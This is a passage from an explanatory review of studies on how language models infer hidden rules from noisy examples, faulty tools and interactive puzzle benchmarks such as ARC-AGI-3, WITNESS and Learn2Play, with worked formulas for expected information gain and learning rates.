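| GPT-4o, list functions | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, list functions | 43.1 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o, Caesar | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Caesar | 50.0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o, Atbash | 48.0 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Atbash | 6.3 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 16.0 |

On list functions, both models did steadily worse as the noise increased. Some of that decline may come from having fewer good examples rather than from being misled by the corrupted ones. A record with three corrupted examples has only seven good ones, which may not be enough to identify some of the functions.

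Even at the highest noise level, the Caesar cipher examples include seven clean words that agree on the shift, and one is enough to reveal it. DeepSeek-V3's fall in accuracy from 50% to 11% is therefore a failure of inference. It failed mostly because it answered before reasoning through the problem. With one corrupted example in ten, it solved 80.5% of the Caesar problems when it reasoned in writing first, compared with 24.3% when it didn't.

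GPT-4o's improvement on the same cipher, from 68.3% to 75.3%, is odd because a scrambled word adds no information about the shift. The gain must come from some change in how the model responded to the prompt. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it, since the scores varied by only about half a point across three runs, both with no noise and with 10% noise. Li and colleagues don't identify the cause.

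A third group of problems used addition in base 7, 8 or 9, and the corrupted examples all followed the same familiar wrong rule, ordinary base-ten addition. GPT-4o solved only 3% of the base-7 problems with or without the corrupted example, even when it reasoned first. It kept describing the sums as base 8, or as decimal sums with a constant added, so its main difficulty was the unfamiliar rule rather than the noise.

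### Steady accuracy, changing answers

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its answers to individual problems change. To detect this, Li and colleagues compared each problem with and without noise and calculated a consistency score:

consistency = (problems solved both times + problems failed both times) / all problems

DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, solved 65 of 100 Atbash problems with clean examples and 65 with one example corrupted. In the second case, it failed 15 of the problems it had solved with clean examples but solved 15 others. It solved 50 both times and failed 20 both times, for a consistency of 70%.

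The model's results might vary this much even without noise, though Li and colleagues see the changes as a sign of instability under noise. Suppose a model always solves 35 of the problems, never solves 5, and succeeds half the time on the other 60. Given the same clean examples twice, it would on average produce exactly the counts above, with 15 problems lost and 15 gained. To attribute the changes to the corrupted example, a tester would also need to repeat the same prompt, as in the feature-swapping test.

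The result for list functions is harder to attribute to chance. Out of 250 problems, DeepSeek-R1 lost 25 and gained 6. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested newer models by putting thousands of made-up words in front of ordinary exam questions. They sampled 20 answers per question with and without the padding and, to supply the missing control, subtracted the change that random sampling alone would produce. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy on one multiple-choice exam changed by only 0.3 percentage points, but its success rate on individual questions changed by an average of 2.4 points.

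Other models were much less stable. On a set of hard science questions, Mistral Large 3 lost 3 points overall, but 53.2 points on the tenth of the questions where the padding hurt most. Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 far steadier, though it still did much worse on some questions. Because the padding was irrelevant text rather than false evidence, the study supports comparing results problem by problem more than it supports any conclusion about noisy records.

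### Finding a clean subset

Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy called Sample-steered Rule Refinement. The system draws several random subsets of the examples and asks the model for a rule that fits each subset, plus one rule for the full set. It runs every rule on all the examples and keeps the one that fits the most. Then it shows the model some examples that this rule fits and some that it doesn't, asks for a revision, and accepts the revision only if it fits more examples.

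Subsets help because some may contain no false examples. If one of ten examples is false, a random subset of five has a 50% chance of leaving it out, and the chance that at least one of five such subsets does so is 97%. If three of the ten are false, the chance of leaving them all out falls to 8% for one subset and 35% for at least one of five. The method should therefore work best when few examples are false.

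At 10% noise, the method raised GPT-4o's score on list functions from 40.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 57.2%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 52.0% to 64.8%. Most of the improvement came before any revision. GPT-4o scored 54.0% using the best of the first batch of rules, but only 42.4% using a majority vote among several attempts that each used all the examples.

As in the remedy for the blicket games, the model proposes rules and a program checks them. The check counts only how many examples a rule fits, which can be a weakness. If one of ten examples is false, the true rule fits nine, but a program that makes an exception for the false one fits all ten. A learner using Bayes' rule would give the program with the exception a low prior.

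All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or January 2025, and no one seems to have directly replicated the experiments on the leading models of 2026. *MIR-Bench* (2025), another benchmark, reports that the harm from wrong examples depends largely on their share of the total, and hardly at all on how many examples there are.

An ideal learner would benefit from more trials. Suppose that two rules disagree on every trial and one result in five is wrong, so each result favours the rule it matches by 4 to 1. Ten trials that split 8 to 2 favour the true rule by 4⁶ to 1, or about 4,000 to 1. A hundred trials that split 80 to 20 favour it by 4⁶⁰ to 1. A model that does no better with more trials is not adding up the evidence, unless the problems it still fails are too hard for it even without noise.

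### A hidden distance

In the tests so far, researchers corrupted the outcomes on purpose. In *Exploring the Learning Capabilities of Language Models using LEVERWORLDS*, Wagner, Feder and Abend (2024) instead made outcomes look random by hiding a cause. Two objects sit on a lever, which tips towards the side with the greater torque (mass times distance from the pivot). The record gives both masses but only one of the distances.

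For example, an object of mass 3 at distance 2 on the left exerts a torque of 6. An object of mass 2 at a hidden distance d on the right exerts a torque of 2d, so the lever tips left if d is less than 3. In one of the paper's worlds, d averages 2.668 with a standard deviation of 1, so the lever would tip left about 63% of the time. With the left object at distance 4 instead, the lever tips left unless d is more than 6, which almost never happens.

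A single noise rate therefore can't describe this record, because the outcome is nearly certain for some arrangements and close to a coin toss for others. A good learner has to give the right probability for each arrangement. Wagner and colleagues scored this with the total variation distance. If p is the true probability of an outcome and p̂ is the model's estimate, then

distance = ½ × (|p̂(left) − p(left)| + |p̂(right) − p(right)|)

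With two outcomes, this is the error in the probability of "left". A model that gives "left" a probability of 90% when the true probability is 63% scores 0.27, and a perfect model scores zero.

The researchers gave OpenAI models up to 1,000 past trials in the prompt and asked for probabilities without explanations. The average distance was 0.424 for GPT-3.5, 0.207 for GPT-4 and 0.235 for GPT-4o, so even the best model was off by about 21 percentage points on average. The average did not fall below 0.1 in any experiment.

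In another test, the model wrote code to prepare the data for logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. GPT-4's average distance rose to 0.55, but this average counted each crash as a distance of 1. The distance was below 0.1 in 22% of runs, and it was never that low when GPT-4 answered directly.

The paper's main comparison is between logistic regression and small language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, whose weights the researchers retrained on the trials. Logistic regression needed far fewer trials to reach the same accuracy. But it was given a clean table of numbers, while the language models were given text and had to work out what the variables were. Wagner and colleagues say the comparison is not strict. It also doesn't show how logistic regression would do against a model that reads the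 trials in its prompt.

The simpler methods show how much it helps to know the form of the rule. Logistic regression did badly when it could only add the inputs, because calculating torque requires multiplying them. A method with the physics built in only had to estimate the hidden distance. At the other extreme, a method that counted outcomes separately for every combination of inputs would need about 4,000 trials for three inputs with five values each, and 12.5 million for eight such inputs.

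GPT-4o is an old model, and the prompt did not let it calculate. A newer model that can run code, like the one that matched the ideal learner in the protein experiments, might do much better on the lever task if it looks for a hidden distance.

### Good surprises and bad surprises

A learner can also go wrong by giving some outcomes more weight than others. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had Claude 1.2 choose between pairs of slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. Before each choice, the model saw a list of its earlier plays and their results. The researchers then looked for the learning rule that best predicted its choices:

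new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate)

The learning rate, α, sets how far one result moves the estimate. The best fit had a rate of 0.86 for results better than expected and 0.08 for results worse than expected. At these rates, if the estimate for a machine is 25 cents, one win raises it to 46.5 cents, and it then takes eight losses in a row to bring it back below 25. Seven other models from the same period, including GPT-4, also showed an asymmetry.

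The pattern depended on how the prompt described the game. When the prompt also included what the other machine would have paid, the model learned more from bad results than from good ones on the machine it had not chosen. In both cases, it gave more weight to results that supported its choice. When the prompt described someone else as the player, the model weighted good and bad results equally. People show the same three patterns, though their asymmetry was weaker in the first experiment.

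These learning rates may not reveal a bias. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, fitted the same kind of rule to an ideal Bayesian learner and still found an apparent preference for good and confirming news. This happens because an ideal learner's rate falls as evidence accumulates. If it starts with no information about how often a machine pays, the first result moves its estimate a third of the way towards that result, and the tenth moves it only a twelfth. It therefore switches machines less and less often, which looks like stubbornness when the fitted rule assumes constant rates.

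These patterns could still reflect near-ideal learning, even though the asymmetry vanished when someone else played. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to earn as much as possible on such tasks, which should bring them close to ideal learning, and these networks showed all three patterns. A better test would give a model the same list of results twice, changing only "you played" to "someone else played", and ask each time what it expects the machine to pay.

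Later studies used more direct measures and found no consistent preference for good news. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that evidence of a patient getting worse moved models' estimates more than equally strong evidence of improvement. This asymmetry remained after the researchers accounted for how far each estimate could move, since an estimate of 20% has more room to rise than to fall. A doctor may have good reason to act sooner on bad news, but the probability estimate should still be accurate.

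*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) tested how a model responded to advice about a question it had already answered. When the model couldn't see its first answer, advice that disagreed with that answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have changed an ideal learner's. Advice that agreed changed it by about the right amount. This is nearly the opposite of the confirmation bias in the slot machine study.

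Researchers can detect overreaction without knowing the correct answer. An ideal learner can't predict whether the next result will raise or lower its estimate, because if it could, it would have adjusted the estimate already. An estimate that keeps jumping and then falling back is therefore a sign of overreaction, while slow, repeated movement in the same direction shows that the learner is reacting too weakly. Using a test based on this idea, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models overreacted to new data rather than clinging to their priors. A model that overreacts will give up a good rule too quickly when one metal ball fails.

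### Agents whose tools return false results

A faulty tool can be worse than no tool for a model that works as an agent, acting in steps and reading the result of each. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to eight steps to answer questions by searching a small encyclopedia. The search tool returned the right pages, nothing useful, or paragraphs from the wrong pages, while the prompt and available actions stayed the same. They ran similar comparisons for checking facts and for solving school mathematics problems with a calculator. Scores run from 0 to 100.

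| Task and model | Correct results | No results | False or misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

GPT-4o could answer many of the questions from memory, but it lost nearly all of that ability when the search tool returned misleading results. A learner that knows how often a source is wrong should never do worse on average by consulting it, since it can ignore what it reads. The agents evidently treated the tool as reliable. Some of the low scores may also come from agents that detected the problem and gave no answer, because answers earn credit only for words that match the correct one.

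Persistent errors caused most of the drop in performance. When an early search misled Qwen2.5-7B but later searches could return the right pages, its score recovered to 39.1. GPT-4o handled a single bad result at the start well and failed only when the bad results continued.

Warning the agents that the tool might be unreliable helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B's responses often sounded more doubtful when it was being misled, but it still followed the false evidence. Zhang and colleagues also had the system repeat each search and reject results that didn't agree. With Qwen2.5-7B, this caught nearly all the false results when corruption was heavy, but the score improved only modestly because the agent then had to rely on its memory. The same check made Llama 3.1 8B perform worse.

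Newer models are vulnerable too, at least when they don't check a tool's output. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems and secretly altered the result of one tool call, for instance by omitting one of an equation's two solutions. Both models got every graded problem right without the alteration, but with it Haiku's accuracy fell to 72.4% and Sonnet's to 81.5%.

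Both models returned to 100% accuracy when the system made them review their work before submitting it. When it only offered them a way to check, their accuracy stayed at around 80%. In those trials, the models were nearly always right if they checked the result in any way, but right in only 12 of 31 cases if they did not. The required review also led each model to wrongly challenge a correct result in one of 31 trials.

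The perfect recovery probably overstates how well a review would work in other settings. The tool failed only once per problem, so a model could get the right result by repeating the call, as happened in 11 of the 55 reviewed trials. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool. If a tool keeps giving the same wrong result on a problem the model can't solve alone, repeating the call will only make the error look more credible.

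### Learning from flipped labels

Random errors in a log are easier to handle because they tend to cancel out. Shang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* with an agent that does household tasks in a text game. A second copy of the model, the curator, reads records of the agent's attempts and proposes a "skill", a short written rule for something like heating an object. The system then runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the skill, and keeps the skill only if it improves the agent's performance without making it noticeably worse at other tasks.

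In one experiment, the researchers flipped 20% of the success and failure labels in the records the curator read and in the tests of each skill. They told the curator that the labels might be wrong, and they used the true outcomes for the final evaluation. Qwen3-8B completed 40.5% of tasks without skills, 47.4% with skills learned from correct labels and 47.6% with skills learned from the flipped ones.

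A comparison with and without the skill can survive random flips. If the true success rate is s and a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the observed rate is

ε + (1 − 2ε) × s

At ε = 0.2, a true improvement of 10 percentage points appears as 6. The skill still looks better on average, but the tester needs roughly three times as many tasks to be equally sure. The largest test of each skill used only 32 tasks of the intended kind, so a useless skill could sometimes pass by luck.

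Reading the skill learned from flipped labels can't account for the whole improvement. The system approved one narrow skill, about using the sink to clean objects, and the agent asked to read it in only 28 of 420 evaluation episodes. Even if reading it had turned a failure into a success in all 28, it would have added 6.7 points, but the reported gain was 7.1. The rest must have come from chance or from the skill's short summary, which the agent can see without opening the full text. Shang and Yang present the result as evidence of robustness for one model at one noise level, and do not claim that noise helps.

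Random flips are also the least harmful form of label noise. If a faulty script always records a certain kind of failure as a success, the errors no longer cancel out. A skill that makes the agent fail that way more often would look like an improvement in every test, no matter how many tasks the tester added.

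## Choosing which trials to run

A log contains only the combinations of features that people happened to try. If two features always appeared together, such as red and metal in the first machine's record, a model that only reads the log can't tell which one matters. A model that can run its own trials can find out by putting in a red wood cube.

Choosing trials also helps with causes that nobody recorded. Suppose operators used the metal objects mostly on warm days. Someone reading the log can't tell whether the metal or the warmth caused the result, but a learner who tries metal and then wood on the same day can. If the storeroom has no red wood and no blue metal, though, the learner can't separate the effects of color and material any better than someone reading the log.

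### Expected information gain

Many possible trials are worth little, so a learner needs a way to compare them before running any. The usual way starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the learner is:

H = −∑ P(h) × log₂ P(h)

Entropy is 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely, 2 bits when four are, and zero when the learner is certain. The expected information gain of a trial t is the amount by which the learner expects t to reduce entropy, averaged over the possible outcomes:

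EIG(t) = H(now) − ∑ P(outcome | t) × H(after outcome)

Suppose a learner has nine objects, one for each combination of red, blue or green with cube, ball or cone. One colour or one shape starts a machine, all six possibilities are equally likely, and the machine works without error. The learner tries the red cube and the machine doesn't start, which rules out "red" and "cube". That leaves "blue", "green", "ball" and "cone", or 2 bits of uncertainty.

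| Next trial | Chance of success | Hypotheses left if it succeeds | Hypotheses left if it fails | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue ball | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 − (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 1 bit |
| red ball | 1/4 | 1 | 3 | 2 − (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.585) = 0.81 bits |

The blue ball is the better choice, even though a success with the red ball would settle the question immediately. If the blue ball succeeds, the best next trial changes only one of its features, such as using a blue cube to test whether the colour or the shape was responsible. The common advice to change one thing at a time is therefore sound after a success, but following it after a failure is slow.

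Testing the red cube again would provide no new information here. Repeating a trial does provide some on the original machine, which reverses one result in ten. When "red" and "metal" are equally likely to be the rule, testing a red wood cube has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits, and testing it a second time adds an expected 0.21 bits.

The formula covers only the hypotheses on the learner's list, so it leaves out the chance that a trial will reveal a rule the learner hasn't thought of. It also evaluates only the next trial and doesn't include the resources a trial takes.

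### Feature World

In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) built a text game called Feature World that requires this kind of search. The model picks up one object at a time and receives a reward of 0 or 1. In the easier version, the objects vary in colour and shape, and one particular colour or shape earns the reward. In the harder version, they also vary in texture, and the reward requires a pair of features, such as a particular colour with a particular texture. The prompt specifies which kind of rule to look for.

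The researchers compared models with an optimal player, which always makes the most informative choice, and a random player, which may pick the same object twice. A model succeeded if it found a rewarding object in no more steps than the optimal player would need in the worst case. Each model played 200 games per condition.

The single-feature search is easy to plan. With three colours and three shapes, a red cube, a blue ball and a green cone cover every possible rule, so three steps are always enough. A player choosing objects at random would succeed within three steps about 70% of the time.

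The player has more to keep track of when the rule is a pair of features. With three textures added, there are 27 possible pairs, and each object tests three of them. Nine well-chosen objects can cover all 27 if every combination is available. But when a rough red cube fails, the player can rule out only the three pairs those features form, not the individual features, and it has to remember those pairs.

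On single features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both sizes of Gemini 2.5 matched or nearly matched the optimal player, even as the number of colours grew. GPT-4o's performance dropped faster but stayed above random. Most models did much worse on pairs, and every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro declined considerably as colours were added. GPT-4o did no better than random with more than seven colours, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to optimal throughout. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

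The text game is scored only up to the first rewarding object, so the scores don't measure how well a model works out which of the object's features mattered. A 3D version tested this. Gemini 1.5 Pro watched video of a factory room with nine objects and told a human player which one to put on a conveyor belt. A green light meant the object had the right colour or shape, and a red light meant it didn't.

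Gemini chose trials that provided enough evidence to identify the rule almost as quickly as an optimal player's trials did, and significantly faster than random ones. However, its final answers about the rule were not significantly better than those it gave after watching random play. In eight of the 15 games, it misread a colour, shape or light, or left out an object. When the researchers removed games with such errors, Gemini was about as accurate on its own trials as on the optimal player's. Seven games is a small sample, but the result suggests that Gemini chose trials well and reasoned well about the evidence, but sometimes misread it.

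### Proposing, testing and revising

Feature World gives the model the form of the rule. RULEARN, a set of 300 text puzzles in *IDEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives it less information. The puzzles are divided equally among three types. In the function puzzles, the player chooses inputs to find the unknown numbers in equations. In the escape rooms, the player works out how the paintings on the walls determine a door code. In the reactor puzzles, the player combines strings of letters to produce a target string without knowing how the reactor joins them.

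The reactor shows how much the choice of trial matters. Its rule might be to put the second string after the first, put it before the first, or insert the shorter string into the middle of the longer one. Combining A with B gives AB under both the first and third rules, so that trial can't distinguish them. Combining AB with C gives ABC, CAB or ACB, depending on the rule, so one trial separates all three.

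He et al. compared an ordinary agent, which reasons briefly before each action, with one called IDEA. IDEA writes down a rule that would explain its observations, plans how to test or use it, and revises the rule as results come in. Each agent had 15 steps. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each solved.

| Puzzle type | GPT-4o, ordinary agent | GPT-4o, IDEA | GPT-4o, given the rule | People |
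|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 62.0 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Escape rooms | 45.0 | 51.0 | 91.0 | 56.0 |
| Reactors | 23.0 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 68.0 |
| All | 43.3 | 50.3 | 66.0 | 63.3 |

GPT-4o solved 91% of the escape rooms once it had the rule, so finding the rule was the main obstacle there. In the reactor puzzles, knowing the rule hardly helped GPT-4o, and people who had to discover the rule themselves did more than twice as well. The human figures are less precise because the 50 participants attempted only 30 of the puzzles between them.

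IDEA cut repeated actions by 30.2%. The same action always gives the same result in these puzzles, so a repeat usually wastes a step. The written rule was less useful when it was wrong, because the models were poor at revising it. GPT-4o's first proposal was correct about 30% of the time, more often than people's. But about 40% of people's revisions improved on the previous rule, a much higher share than any model's. Three of the paper's co-authors judged the proposals and revisions. Llama 3 70B almost never revised its rule in the reactor puzzles, because it failed to detect that the results contradicted the rule.

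Warrier and colleagues found a related difference in their grid worlds, where players could explore freely and reset the world at any time. A reset lets a player return to the same starting point and change one action to see its effect. People used resets in all 43 worlds, while Claude 4 Sonnet didn't use them in 31. People also repeated more of their earlier actions after a reset than the models did, as they would if they wanted to vary one step. This is only a correlation, and the study doesn't show that more resets would have helped the models.

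### Learning over several attempts

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 text games with odd hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players get ten attempts at each of the five hardest games and five at each of the others, and they can use what happened in earlier attempts. The games share a scoring scale, and the five hardest count for half of the total score.

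The table shows each player's best and average attempts. OpenCode and Claude Code are harnesses, the software around a model that determines what input it receives, what actions it can take and what it keeps from earlier steps.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best person on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
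| Best three people on each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Best five people on each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

People lead only because the top row uses the best score among the 21 to 30 people who played each game, while each model's score is an average of three runs. The leading models scored higher than the best five people, who averaged 75.1, and therefore higher than the average participant.

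The best three people on each game varied their actions more between attempts than the models did. After a worse attempt, they went on to set a personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the models. Li and colleagues suggest that people explore more broadly, while models keep using a strategy that partly works.

In the game logs, weaker models sometimes changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell which one had made the difference. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini picked dishes by their position on the menu and ignored his reactions. Kimi K3 used his reactions to decide which property of the food to test next.

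A dish's position on a menu can act as a surface cue. If the third dish is the sweet one, choosing by position and choosing by sweetness give the same result until the menu changes. Li and colleagues tested whether models rely on such cues by changing the characters, objects or layouts between attempts while keeping the rules the same. With these changes, Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.90 points to 2.23, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster when the details changed.

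Notes from earlier attempts can discourage useful trials. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one system running on Claude Opus 5 wrote itself a rule after a single combination failed. The rule excluded many other combinations, including one that would have worked. The original record would have shown how little evidence there was for the rule. Kimi K3 did better overall with its complete past records than with four methods of processing them, but Claude Opus 5 achieved higher best scores with two of those methods than with the complete records.

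### Giving the model the rule

When a model loses one of these games, its score doesn't show whether the model failed to find the rule or failed to use it. RULEARN separated these two failures by giving GPT-4o the rule, and two newer benchmarks do the same with current models.

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WITNESS*, had models draw a path across a grid. Hidden rules decide which paths count, and after a rejected path the game marks the cells that broke a rule. Each of the 17 private test games has 20 levels, with the first five introducing the rules on small grids. A solved level earns a score of

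(actions people needed / actions the model needed)²

with a cap of 1.15, and an unsolved level earns zero. Using twice as many actions as people therefore earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and the total runs from 0 to 100.

Of 18 models, Claude Fable 5 did best on the first five levels, scoring 36.4. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.6, GPT-6 Astra Pro 29.8 and Qwen3.5-9B 1.0. Fable 5 solved 414 of the 1,700 levels across its runs (24%). It never attempted most of the others, because a run ends at the first level the model can't solve. GPT-6 Astra Pro came first over all 20 levels and finished ten of its 85 games, while Fable 5 finished two.

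For eight public games, the researchers then added a card stating the true rules to the prompt. For comparison, they used general advice of the same length. Both texts also explained the game controls.

*Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to pictures. Its 40 puzzles are black-and-white line art, with no explanation of how to solve them and no feedback before the final answer. In November 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 26.7%. For ten of the puzzles, the researchers wrote a hint stating the core rule and a control hint explaining only how to describe the puzzle's state.

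| Test and model | With the control text | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| WITNESS, Claude Opus 5 (score) | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| WITNESS, Qwen3.8-27B (score) | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Visual Cipher Bench, GPT-6 Astra (% solved) | 23.3 | 70.0 |
| Visual Cipher Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol (% solved) | 20.0 | 66.7 |
| Visual Cipher Bench, GPT-6 Luna (% solved) | 6.7 | 16.7 |

For the stronger models, finding the rules was the main difficulty. With the rule card, Claude Opus 5 solved every level in all 40 runs. The weaker models gained little from the card, so they would probably have failed even if they had found the rules. But Qwen3.8-27B had its extended reasoning switched off in this test, and might have used the card better with it on.

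Across the three models in the picture test, accuracy rose from 12.2% with no hint to 51.1% when they were given the rule. The increase was largest on puzzles about inferring a rule from examples, where accuracy rose from zero to 85.2%, though only three of the ten puzzles were of this kind. On logic puzzles, the models solved 22.2% even with the rule. They often tried every combination instead of using the puzzle's constraints to narrow the search.

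A model can fail to discover a rule because it runs poor trials or because it draws the wrong conclusion from good ones. The WITNESS card replaces both steps, so it doesn't show which one caused the failure. In Visual Cipher Bench, models don't choose trials, and every puzzle contains enough evidence for a unique answer, so wrong answers must come from how the models used that evidence. Their working supports this, since most wrong answers came from a model that found a rule for some of the examples and never checked the rest. In successful runs, the models wrote down several candidate rules and tested each one against every example.

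In games with trials, a tester can check the steps in order, starting with how many hypotheses fit the results of the model's own trials. If several fit, the model needed better trials or more of them. If only one fits and the model states another, its inference was wrong, as sometimes happened in the blicket games even with ideal trials. If the model states the right rule and still loses, it failed to apply the rule. This happened to Claude Opus 5 in a Learn2Play game about an inn with haunted rooms. It correctly identified which rooms were dangerous for which guests, but it assigned safe rooms as guests arrived and had none left for a later guest.

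### ARC-AGI-3 and the importance of memory

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is the best-known test of this kind. It puts a model into small visual games without telling it the rules or the goal. Scores have risen very quickly, and they depend heavily on the harness.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 under the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its score tripled when the system kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With these changes, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Unlike a list of past moves, the earlier reasoning records why the model made each move, including which hypothesis the move was meant to test.

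GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness by September, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The same model scored 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, EconoTimes (2026) reported in October. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with such an adapter in results released on December 4, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The winner of the separate competition, whose entries must run offline, scored 72.56%.

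Success at discovering the rules of one set of games may not fully carry over to another. Ning and colleagues ran WITNESS with Prime-Agent, a harness that lets a model write and run code and that had reached 95% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. With Prime-Agent, Claude Opus 5's score on WITNESS rose from 30.6 to 68.1, but many levels remained unsolved.

Some of that rise came from programs that submitted several paths in one turn and found the right one by trying them in the game, which can solve a level without identifying the rule. The score was 55.3 without those levels, and 4.4 counting only levels where the model produced the winning moves without code. A program can also be a way of testing a rule against past results, so the lower score doesn't show that code replaced the model's reasoning.

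### Training on hidden-rule puzzles

Ning and colleagues also tested whether practice makes a model better at finding new rules. They trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on 22 WITNESS games. The model received a point for each level solved, a bonus for finishing a game, and a small penalty for each response. None of the rules in the private test games appeared in training.

On those games, the model's score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. It improved both on new combinations of rules it had practised and on entirely new kinds of rules, but it still failed most levels. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B didn't improve with the same training.

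Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks, with an average gain of 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside tests of rule-finding. The clearest gains were on deciphering invented codes (4.8 points) and on a test of how many hypotheses a model rules out in its first five experiments (2.3 points). The second gain is direct evidence that the model chose better trials, though it is small.

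The researchers also tried giving extra credit to attempts in which the model proposed a rule it still held at the end of a successful game. This worked no better than crediting every step equally. The model can hold a wrong rule for a whole game if no trial contradicts it, so the extra credit sometimes went to wrong rules.

### A separate thinker

An agent in an unfamiliar world often gets no explanation when an action fails. In the household game ALFWorld, the reply may be only "Nothing happened". The agent may have tried to pick up a cup while standing in the wrong place, or while already holding something. Neither constraint appears in the instructions, and an agent that doesn't suspect a hidden rule may repeat the same action until it runs out of steps.

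In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) divided the work between two models, an actor and a thinker. The actor chooses each action after a short thought. The thinker reads the whole history and treats failed or confusing actions as signs of a hidden rule. It summarises progress, proposes a rule that would explain the failures and suggests a new plan, which the actor reads before continuing. The thinker is designed to run when the actor seems stuck, but in the experiments it ran every six steps.

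The researchers trained a thinker with 7 billion parameters. Its reasoning was hard to grade, so they graded the result. The thinker wrote one piece of advice partway through a task and received a reward if the actor then made progress within a limited number of steps. Rewarding several pieces of advice for the same outcome made training unstable, because useful and useless advice received the same credit.

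Across five text games, the trained thinker raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 27.8 to 46.7 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 40.9 to 54.3. Llama gained most on the two games that had also supplied the training tasks. A thinker ten times as large but without this training raised Llama's score only to 34.6, though it helped Qwen2.5-7B slightly more than the trained one did. With the trained thinker, Llama repeated itself less, and its actions had a wider range of results.

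The gains were not universal, as Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 25.4 to 20.9 on a set of planning problems. Chen and colleagues measured only progress on the tasks, not whether the thinker's rules were correct, so some of the benefit may have come from the new plans.

When actions sometimes fail by chance, as in the Box Task, a model could invent a rule to explain a random failure, such as a stiff lock. It would do better to repeat the failed action once before proposing a new rule.

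## When the rule changes without notice

If an action that has always worked keeps failing, bad luck becomes a poor explanation, and the rule may have changed. An unannounced change like this is called rule drift. The Bayesian formula used so far doesn't account for it, and trials from before the change are evidence about a rule that no longer holds.

### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

The standard test of how people cope with such changes dates from the 1940s. Four cards lie on the table, and the player matches each new card to one of them by colour, shape or number of symbols. The only feedback is "right" or "wrong". After a run of correct answers, the correct feature changes without warning.

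Suppose the four cards show one red circle, two green triangles, three blue crosses and four yellow stars. The rule is colour until the player makes ten correct matches in a row, then changes to shape.

| Turn | New card | Player matches by | Card chosen | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three red triangles | number | three blue crosses | Wrong |
| 2 | two blue circles | colour | three blue crosses | Right |
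| 3–11 | nine more cards | colour | same colour each time | Right |
| 12 | one green star | colour | two green triangles | Wrong |
| 13 | four red crosses | colour | one red circle | Wrong |
| 14 | two yellow circles | number | two green triangles | Wrong |
| 15 | three green stars | shape | four yellow stars | Right |

Colour is the relevant feature up to turn 11. From turn 12 it is a surface cue, and it is unusually likely to mislead a model because ten successes in the record support it.

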